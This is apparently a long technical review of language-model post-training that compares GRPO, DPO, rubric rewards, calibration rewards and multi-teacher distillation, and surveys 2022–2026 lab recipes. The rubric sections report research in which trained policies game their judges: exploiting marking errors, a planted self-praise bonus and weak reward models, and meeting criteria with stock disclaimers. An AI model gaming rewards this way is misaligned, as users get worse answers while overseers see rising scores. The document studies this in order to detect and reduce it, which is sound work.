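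*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) likens GRPO to DPO, which learns from the contrast between two responses. If GRPO also learns mainly from the contrast between responses, it shouldn't need large groups. With two responses per prompt instead of 16, GRPO kept 98.1% of its performance and took 21% of the training time. The paper's first version called the two settings "on par".

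*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that groups of two suit problems the policy solves 30% to 70% of the time, and recommends larger groups for hard ones. At a success rate of 5%, a group of two contains both a right and a wrong answer only 9.5% of the time, while a group of 16 does 56% of the time. But 16 responses also make eight groups of two, and at least one of those is mixed about 55% of the time. Large groups may therefore matter mainly when the developer has few hard problems to choose from.

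The methods are related but not interchangeable. The calculation doesn't cover graded rewards, and two averages of the same differences can point in different directions if weighted differently. GRPO also doesn't strictly need fresh responses. Yao's *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* treats a close relative of GRPO as a method for older data, and recommends limiting the size of updates and controlling which responses it learns from.

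### When old or borrowed responses are enough

Delta learning is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a policy has to learn from its own responses, since both responses in each pair come from other models. Training on such pairs can produce a large gain, though fresh pairs from the policy itself might have increased it further. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs from other models was safer than training on the models' own.

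As Zhao and colleagues point out, online preference tuning is also limited to the fresh responses its policy produces. If a model never asks a useful clarifying question, more samples from it won't include one, but another model's might. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed set chosen to vary in every feature. In their theory, two rounds of DPO on this mixture are enough, however poor the starting model's coverage is.

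Sampling can also be expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train research agents without running them during training. An SFT model makes several attempts at each task, and the two best are paired with the two worst, for about 21,000 pairs in total. Although the training is offline, the pairs come from the model that DPO starts with, much like the old pairs that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

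*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) suggests that fresh samples help only above a certain evaluation budget. It compares online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, scoring each prediction from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the real structure. With a budget of 100 evaluations, the two methods scored about the same. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The test covered one protein, and language models may behave differently.

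Comparisons that change both the loss and the responses can't show which matters more. Li found that online reinforcement learning beat offline DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but didn't test online DPO, so the study can't show how much of that lead came from fresh responses. The controlled comparisons by Lanchantin et al. and Tang et al. are more useful, but their largest policies had 8 and 11 billion parameters, respectively. If the trend with shuffled data continues, much larger models might need fresh responses less.

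### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train the same model with DPO and with a version of GRPO that can handle old data. Each method would train separately on responses from four sources: the starting model, a copy of the current policy refreshed every 100 updates, the current policy itself, and a group of other models. All eight combinations would need the same prompts, scorer, number of responses, amount of tuning and treatment of the reference model, with several training runs each.

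They could then save the fresh responses from each GRPO run and train DPO on them in the same order, and likewise train GRPO on the responses from online DPO. If DPO does as well on GRPO's responses as on its own, good data at the right stage of training is enough, even if the policy didn't write it. If DPO does much worse, the responses need to match the policy's current mistakes.

The experiment should cover both mathematics, using a verifier that labels old and new responses equally accurately, and chat, using new human judgments. Repeating it at several model sizes, up to at least 70 billion parameters, would show whether larger models have less need for fresh responses.

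## Whether checkable rewards can replace preferences on open-ended tasks

A program can check that a letter of condolence is under 200 words, but not that it is kind. Training on problems that programs can check doesn't seem to be enough for open-ended tasks like this. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested several small reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics and similar problems. Across three chat tests and one creative writing test, these models averaged 10 to 25 points lower than similar models that the researchers had trained on everyday requests.

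One part of the RLVR recipe, reasoning at length before replying, did carry over to chat. Bhaskar and colleagues had their models reason before each reply, then scored only the reply, using a reward model trained on preferences. With GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on the chat tests when it reasoned first and 35.8 when it didn't. The reward still came from preferences, though, and rubrics are an attempt to get it from another source.

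### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A person or a model writes the criteria, and a second model, the judge, marks each one as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. GRPO or another update rule then trains on this reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which they phrased as mistakes to avoid, got 0.9. Suppose a user has twisted an ankle and asks what to do:

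| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get medical help if the ankle can't take any weight | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests resting and raising the ankle | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says how long recovery usually takes | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids telling the user to exercise through the pain | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, out of 2.9 | | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both responses get a reward of 0.66. If a third response in the group meets all four criteria, it gets 1.0 and the group's average is 0.77, so GRPO makes the third response more likely and the other two less likely. A doctor might object to the tie, since response B leaves out the warning that matters most.

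Gunjal and colleagues point out that training with a rubric is ordinary RLVR when the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. The ankle rubric instead needs a model to decide whether each criterion is met.

### Where the gains came from in the first experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score out of 10 instead of adding up separate marks. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained using a judge with no rubric on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on difficult multiple-choice science questions.

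A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
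| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. Much of the apparent benefit of rubrics may therefore come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. The importance labels made little difference, and a model trained without them scored slightly higher (38.8% against 37.2%).

These experiments can't show that rubrics are better than preferences, because none of the alternatives used DPO or a trained reward model. GPT-4o-mini also graded the responses in both training and the main tests, so a policy that had learned only to get high scores from that model would have looked like a better policy.

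### Rubrics against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with other ways of labelling preference pairs, using DPO throughout and changing only the labelling. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each user request, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked them against a checklist it had written for that request. For items such as a required keyword, the larger model also wrote a short program to do the check, and the item's score was the average of the model's mark and the program's result. In the other runs, the labels came from one of two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or from the same Qwen judge without a checklist.

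The first two tests below measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two cover general chat, with corrections for style or length:

| Source of labels for DPO | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
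| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title is right about detailed instructions but not about general chat, where Skywork scored higher on both tests. The checklist helped the judge, which did worse on all four tests without one. It also took a lot of computing, with about four days on eight processors needed to mark the responses.

Rubrics did better on chat once researchers used preferences to train the models that write and apply them. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria and another to judge responses by them. They rewarded the first model when its criteria led the second to score the preferred response in a pair higher, and they rewarded the second for ranking the pair correctly. To avoid ties, they replaced each true-or-false mark with the judge's probability of answering "true" minus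 its probability of answering "false".

They used the result to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Update | Reward | IFEval, all constraints met | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72.5 | 36.2 |
| DPO | Skywork | 68.0 | 41.5 |
| DPO | Learned rubrics | 75.6 | 45.7 |
| GRPO | Skywork | 72.3 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | Learned rubrics | 76.2 | 49.3 |

GRPO training with learned rubrics gave scores about 4 points higher than GRPO training with the Skywork reward model, on both AlpacaEval and IFEval. This compares the rewards better than the DPO results do, because Jiang and colleagues took the DPO scores for Skywork from earlier work. With learned rubrics, GRPO beat DPO by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.6 on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. Some of GRPO's lead may come from training on fresh responses, because the DPO pairs were fixed before training.

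As with RLVR, training can't reinforce a criterion that no response in the group meets. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, added the criteria the model often missed to the prompt as hints. They kept a hinted response only if it scored above the average of the responses generated without hints, then trained the model to produce it without the hint. Compared with ordinary rubric training, this raised average scores by 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.3 at 14 billion, with a gain of 6.0 on creative writing.

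### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies trained on rubrics really improve. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses.

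When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, many of the apparent gains were marking errors. Of the criteria it marked as newly met by the policy, all three frontier models rejected 39% early in the medical run and 65% by the end. Typically, GPT-4o-mini had given credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for something the response only implied. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

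A better judge didn't fix the problem with the rubrics themselves. After medical training with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

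About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for including something. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in a good answer than all the ways an answer can ramble or mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask doctors to compare the answers, and they trained only once in each setting. Still, the same judges reversed their verdict without the rubric, which makes the reward hard to trust.

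Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on 402 prompts, using criteria written by experts and a judge that cost about $12. Responses became a third shorter, and more of them earned full marks. The prompts asked the model to follow specific instructions, and padding may raise scores less on such tasks.

The judge can also have a bias that isn't in the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added such biases. In one run, they added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained self-praise. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with the self-praise bonus, the score after training was 36.1. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset.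 This took about 70 to 480 training steps, so a short trial could easily miss it.

Rubrics also become less useful as the policy improves. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often model-written rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. They agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% from a stronger one. (Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.) GPT-4.1 then compared excellent responses and added criteria for whatever set them apart. Agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 47.9%, and the trained policy's win rate on health prompts rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. The policy's quality still fell eventually, as it does with other learned rewards, but only after longer training.

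### Do rubrics end the need for preferences?

Rubrics can remove the need for people to compare thousands of responses. The checklist experiment used no hand labels. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained even researches and writes its own rubrics.

But a judge model's score is still a learned judgment. The judge has usually been trained on preferences itself, so people's preferences affect the reward even if the developer collects no preference pairs. Jiang and colleagues trained their rubrics on preference pairs, and Zhang and colleagues improved theirs by comparing responses. Someone also has to choose the criteria. A rubric for a short story might reward a clear ending, but a reader who likes ambiguity would write a different rubric.

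Supporters can reply that anyone can read a rubric and correct it. In the ankle example, doubling the weight of the warning raises response A's reward to 0.74 and lowers B's to 0.49. To make the same change to a reward model, a developer would have to collect suitable pairs and retrain it. When early models began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, the checklist researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no irrelevant material.

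This advantage depends on someone noticing the problem. The criteria didn't mention the bonus for self-praise, so nobody could have found it by reading them. Missing criteria are also hard to spot, and *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of model-written rubrics that award full marks to poor responses.

Developers therefore need a check from outside the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly scores the policy's responses with a second, stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the second judge's don't, the policy is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. Because both judges use the same rubric, this comparison wouldn't reveal a missing criterion. The obvious way to find one is to compare whole answers without the rubric, which means collecting preferences again, though far fewer than a reward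 model needs for training.

When an answer key exists, it is still the better reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model on mathematics using a judge that never saw the correct answers. Random rewards produced no significant gain, so the judge provided useful information. But on problems that the starting model mostly failed, training with the judge raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.9 points and did worse than training with the answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that combined answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open questions and did better than with either alone.

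### When guessing pays

Even when a question has one right answer, a model can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing averages 0.3, while admitting doubt always gets 0. This reward favors guessing however unsure the model is.

Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. With a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know". In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. If the verifier also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the penalty gives the model no reason to admit doubt.

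Benchmarks encourage guessing in the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests used in popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Training a model to express uncertainty may therefore lower its scores.

A fixed penalty makes the model decide whether to answer, but the user still can't tell a 55% guess from a near certainty. Damani and colleagues at MIT addressed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by having the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. With a = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

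a − (q − a)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.4 for reporting 100% confidence, 0 for reporting 0%, and 0.09 for reporting the true 30%. If the chance of being right is p, reporting p always earns the highest average reward, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

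*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that a logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence but could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the model had a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to each question, then rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. The model doesn't have to state its confidence. After training, agreement between samples should be a better guide to whether an answer is right.

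Both methods require knowing which answers are correct, so neither works directly on advice or essays. A rubric could include a criterion for admitting uncertainty, but a policy might learn to satisfy it with a stock disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that criteria requiring safety disclaimers can be met this way.

### Training on written safety policies

A checklist drawn from the user's request works poorly for judging refusals, because the checklist for a harmful request lists what is needed to fulfill it. On a standard safety benchmark of labelled response pairs, checklist scores matched the labelled preference 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The checklist researchers say their method is not a substitute for safety training.

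Developers can instead write down which requests a model should refuse and how it should respond to the rest. A model that sees such a policy in its prompt can reason about it, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that long policies slow every response and that the model may miss the relevant rule. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, trains the model to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it in the prompt. The model first imitates examples of such reasoning, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a judge that can read the policy scores its responses. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to trick into giving harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

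*STAR-1* (2025) shows how a smaller team can prepare the data. The team defined eight categories of harm and wrote a policy for each, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states its aim and how to handle requests of that kind. The team matched 41,000 harmful requests with the relevant policies, had a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer for each request, and selected about 1,000 of these examples for training.

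A written policy gives reasons for a refusal, whereas a preference pair shows only which response was preferred. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, a policy could have given the judge criteria for choosing between two refusals or accepting both. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* finds that unsafe behaviour can persist after a model is trained on a policy, and traces this behaviour to the base model.

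## Whether one method replaced another in practice

For two weeks in late 2023, researchers argued on X about whether DPO had made reinforcement learning unnecessary for training on preferences. In Interconnects, Lambert listed the main posts. Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF for years, restarted the argument on 21 November. He wrote that DPO was "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data" because it lacks exploration and a reward. On 29 November, Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary" for modern RLHF, and a long exchange followed.

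Three of DPO's developers joined in. Eric Mitchell posted changes that would limit overfitting, the weakness that IPO was meant to fix. Rafael Rafailov listed experiments that researchers should run publicly before calling either kind of algorithm better. Archit Sharma compared DPO with IPO and with a variant that assumes some labels are wrong, and found similar win rates for all three. He didn't include reinforcement learning, so his comparison couldn't answer Rush's question.

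Lambert called the evidence "not conclusive". He discussed Nvidia's comparison, which used a high learning rate for DPO, and Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Starling's developers chose a reinforcement learning method after DPO brought no significant improvement. However, their starting model had already been through another form of offline preference training, which may have left DPO little to add. Lambert thought it was partly chance that the first strong open models used DPO, and he expected a clear answer to take at least six more months.

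Later experiments have largely answered two of his questions: how DPO's implicit reward compares with a separate reward model, and whether DPO can learn from scores such as test results.

### Claims that a method is dead

Later announcements went further than anyone in that exchange. In *Post-Training in 2026*, Chavez describes RLHF with human preference labels as the standard recipe of a year earlier and writes, "That recipe is dead." But Chavez later writes that RLHF "hasn't been fully replaced", and the article's diagram of a modern pipeline still includes a preference-tuning stage.

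DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the specialist models that it distilled into DeepSeek V4. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) nonetheless says that V4's post-training "replaces reinforcement learning" with distillation.

### What developers report doing

The developers' own recipes are a better guide. The order of stages in the table comes from Lambert and Timbers's June 2026 survey for InstructGPT, Llama 3, Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 and GLM-5. The other rows come from 2026 technical reports: Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, *DeepSeek-V4*, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, *Motif 3*, and *Micius-Flash*, which describes a model for semiconductor engineering. "Distillation" here means training one model to match the token probabilities of several specialist models.

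| Model | Stages and update rules | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (March 2022) | SFT, PPO | Human demonstrations, then a reward model |
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | Six rounds of SFT and DPO | A reward model picks responses for SFT; preference pairs for DPO |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | SFT, DPO, PPO | Example responses, preference pairs, verifier |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | SFT, GRPO, SFT, GRPO | Verifier in the first GRPO stage; verifier and reward models in the second |
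| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | SFT, DPO, RL | Example responses, preference pairs, verifier |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | SFT, RL for each specialist, distillation | Verifiers and rubric judges, then specialists' probabilities plus outcome rewards |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | SFT, then RL for reasoning, agents and general use | Rewards not listed in the survey |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | SFT and GRPO for each specialist, distillation | Verifiers and a rubric judge, then specialists' probabilities |
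| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | SFT, GRPO, two rounds of distillation | Mainly verifiers, then specialists' probabilities; a reward model for the chat specialist |
| Solar Open 2 (July 2026) | Twelve specialists, distillation | Last stage: specialists' probabilities |
| Motif 3 (August 2026) | SFT, seven specialists, distillation | Last stage: specialists' probabilities |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | RL, distillation | Last stage: specialists' probabilities |
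| Micius-Flash (November 2026) | SFT for each of four specialists, distillation | Example responses, then specialists' probabilities |

The last four rows show that distillation has spread, but because they are only examples, they don't show how common it is. In June, Lambert and Timbers described it as surging but not universal. Moonshot didn't use it in this form for Kimi K2.5, nor did Microsoft for MAI-Thinking-1, and Nvidia left it out of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

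### Where DPO went

Finbarr Timbers, who worked with Lambert on Olmo 3 at the research institute Ai2, thinks DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1. He says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that most developers still use preferences, but as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

Developers still use DPO to train several smaller open models. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, where DPO followed SFT to improve written-out reasoning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised version of DPO on semi-online data before a final round of RLVR. For the Nemotron 3 release of December 2025, Nvidia combined DPO with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad.

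Lambert offers a plausible hypothesis for why DPO suits recipes like Olmo's. Olmo 3's SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose responses were quite unlike what its own base model would have written. He suggests that this mismatch left small flaws, which DPO reduced, and that a lab has fewer of these flaws when its SFT data comes from its own models.

Timbers suspects that fashion played a part and that labs may have dropped methods without testing them carefully. He points to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage and saw what he calls "pretty massive gains". This example supports learned rewards rather than DPO in particular, but it suggests that a method can go out of fashion while it still works. In the same Interconnects conversation, Lambert says that DPO with verifiable rewards would probably work too and is just "intellectually less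 appealing". Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues support his claim that it would work.

### What became of the reward model

Reward models have mostly changed form rather than disappeared. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek stopped using models that output a single number for each response. In V4, the policy itself judges responses against a rubric, reasoning before it gives a score. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations.

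Nvidia still calls its version RLHF. To train the chat specialist for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it built a reward model that reasons about two responses and scores each one. The reward model can also follow written principles, so the developers can change what they reward without retraining it. Nvidia made it as large as the policy because it had seen larger policies exploit weaker reward models more. Gao and colleagues didn't find this effect in their 2022 experiments, so it may depend on scale or on the kind of task.

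Nvidia also used RLHF data when training a specialist model for instruction following and factuality, though most of the training used checkable rewards. Nvidia added the RLHF data to keep the model from overfitting to its training environments and losing general helpfulness.

### How multi-teacher distillation works

Labs want one model that can do mathematics, write software and hold a conversation. Training on everything in one reinforcement learning run can improve one of these skills while making another worse. When Nvidia added environments, each domain also supplied fewer of the examples in a batch, which weakened the signal for that domain.

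Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the alternative that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. The name stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developers first give a base model general SFT, then make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning on one domain. These specialists become the teachers, and another copy of the SFT model becomes the student. The student writes a response to each prompt, and the teacher for that domain reads it and gives a probability to every token the student wrote. In the simplest version, each token's advantage is

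A = log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −1.39. When they agree, it is zero.

A verifier typically gives one reward for a response of several thousand tokens, whereas a teacher model scores each token. Training with a teacher also doesn't require comparing a group of responses. Nvidia used one response per prompt and found no benefit from using more.

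The objective is closer to the older methods than the new name suggests. For whole responses, the student minimises its KL divergence from the teacher, which is the same as maximising

E[ log (π_teacher(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the shared objective with β = 1, and the reward is the log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward, computed from the teacher. The usual update is an approximation because it doesn't credit a token for its effect on later tokens.

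Labs disagree about how much of the teacher model's output to use and whether to combine it with outcome rewards. DeepSeek found that scoring only the tokens the student generated made training unstable, so it matches the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Nvidia tried matching the full vocabulary and got consistently worse results on some agent tasks. *Motif 3* describes software that can match the full vocabulary, but its developers scored only the generated tokens. Xiaomi's default for MiMo-V2-Flash adds outcome rewards to the teacher's signal, while Motif 3's developers turned those rewards off.

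### How much better is it?

Ma and colleagues compared several ways of combining three specialists, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The mathematics and instruction-following scores below are averages of two tests. The last column is the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over the three domains:

| Training | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Share kept |
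|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 1 |
| RL on all domains together | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| RL on one domain after another | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

Distillation scores 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points higher than a single mixed reinforcement learning run, depending on the domain. On the software test, which has 500 problems, 1.6 points is eight problems, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Several of the researchers work at Xiaomi, which had already adopted distillation. They also report that distillation needed far fewer samples than mixed reinforcement learning, about 30,000 instead of at least 150,000 for software engineering, but the 30,000 seems to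 leave out the samples used to train the specialist models.

The comparison with SFT is more informative. Timbers had said he didn't know how much better on-policy distillation was than imitating the specialists' responses. In this experiment, on-policy distillation scored 4.6 points higher than SFT on software engineering, about a point higher on mathematics and slightly lower on instruction following.

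Nvidia's results for a much larger model show where the method stops helping:

| Benchmark | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
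| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student outperformed its teacher on command-line tasks but gained little on expert questions. That teacher had been trained on a large set of solutions by DeepSeek V4, but the student had not. Nvidia's explanation is that a teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes, so if the student rarely tries the kind of reasoning that makes the teacher better, the feedback conveys little of it.

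Some of the larger gains also depended on a short round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation. Without it, the score on web research rose only to 33.0. Nvidia gives no score for the SFT alone, so part of the improvement may come from imitation. It didn't test whether a longer mixed run with the same extra data and compute would have done as well.

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is more critical. In tests on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on instruction following varied several times more than feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates, and the student learned little from the mathematics teacher. The researchers conclude that developers also have to decide how strongly each teacher's feedback should count. Nvidia saw a related problem with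 Nemotron 3.5 Super, where some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell.

### Org charts, software and staff

If the measured advantage is this uncertain, labs probably have other reasons for adopting the method. The clearest reason is that it lets many people work at once. Ma and colleagues point out that each specialist can have its own settings and that a failed run doesn't hold up the others. In a single mixed run, one team's change to the coding rewards could spoil another team's work on chat. Lambert and Timbers call the ability to divide post-training across an organisation "a big win".

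Nvidia discovered a drawback of dividing the work when it combined the pieces. Its teams had developed the teachers and the student in parallel, often with different SFT data, so the student's responses were unlike those some of the teachers had been trained on. Nvidia added the extra round of SFT to fix this.

At Ai2, by contrast, Lambert says that Olmo 3 was pushing the limits of what the institute could organise, because in building a complicated recipe "you really are wrangling an org chart". The team therefore added reasoning to its existing three-stage recipe from Tülu 3 instead of rebuilding its process around large-scale reinforcement learning. He thinks this choice limited how far the model could improve, but he isn't sure the more elaborate approach would have helped at Olmo's size, 7 to 32 billion parameters.

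Existing software also makes some methods easier to adopt than others. In 2023, DPO spread partly because developers could easily add it to the toolkits they already used. On-policy distillation is now similarly easy to add at labs that do reinforcement learning, since the simplest version changes only how the software computes the advantage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, comes with official examples for several teachers.

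Running the software at scale is much harder. Nvidia's reinforcement learning jobs used more than 3,000 processors and at first took over half an hour to start. The engine that generates text caused 56% of the software failures, and the sandboxes and tools the model uses caused another 36%. Ordinary DPO needs none of these components during training. A lab with engineers to keep such a system running can choose methods that a small team can't, regardless of benchmark results.

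A new team may also prefer a familiar training recipe. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, combined them by supervised fine-tuning on their outputs, and finished with another reinforcement learning run. Timbers thought this was a good decision because he had often seen recipes fail when a team changed too much at once.

These can be sound reasons. If ten teams have three months to build a model, a method that lets them work separately may give the best result, even if one carefully tuned run could match it in principle. But a team of four doesn't need to coordinate that many groups, so a large lab's choice isn't much evidence about which method the smaller team should use.

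### What labs don't publish

The recipes in the table come from developers who chose to publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less, and Lambert says he is describing only the companies that share their details. He has tried to learn how labs divide their computing between pretraining and post-training, and says this is one of the hardest things to get from them. When Timbers suggested that the largest labs don't need preference pairs built from strong and weak models, Lambert added that the labs might use them without saying so.

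AI companies usually disclose only part of how they train their models. When OpenAI explained its sycophancy problem in 2025, for example, it didn't say which update rule it used or how it weighted its rewards. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence whether these companies have abandoned DPO.

Even detailed reports are selective. Lambert warns that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 may be closer to the others than they look, because each team decided what to describe. The details can also conflict. Timbers says both teams changed the sampling temperature during training, but one report recommends starting high and the other starting low. DeepSeek's first report on R1 was unusually open. It gave a reason for each stage and described two approaches that had failed, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) documents.

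### Which replacements are real

A method has been replaced in a recipe only if something else now does its job. By that standard, some of the changes are real replacements, while others moved a method or added a new one beside it:

| Older part | What happened to it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value network | DeepSeek and Nvidia use GRPO | Replacement in those recipes |
| Reward model that only outputs a number | DeepSeek V4 uses a judge that reasons first | Replacement of the scorer, not of learned judgment |
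| Separate DPO stage | Most leading open recipes reward preferences during RL; several smaller models keep DPO | Partial replacement |
| RL with a learned reward | Verifiers took over mathematics and code, but chat still needs a judge | Addition, with a narrower role for the older method |
| Final RL run on all domains | DeepSeek V4 uses distillation from specialists | Replacement of one stage |

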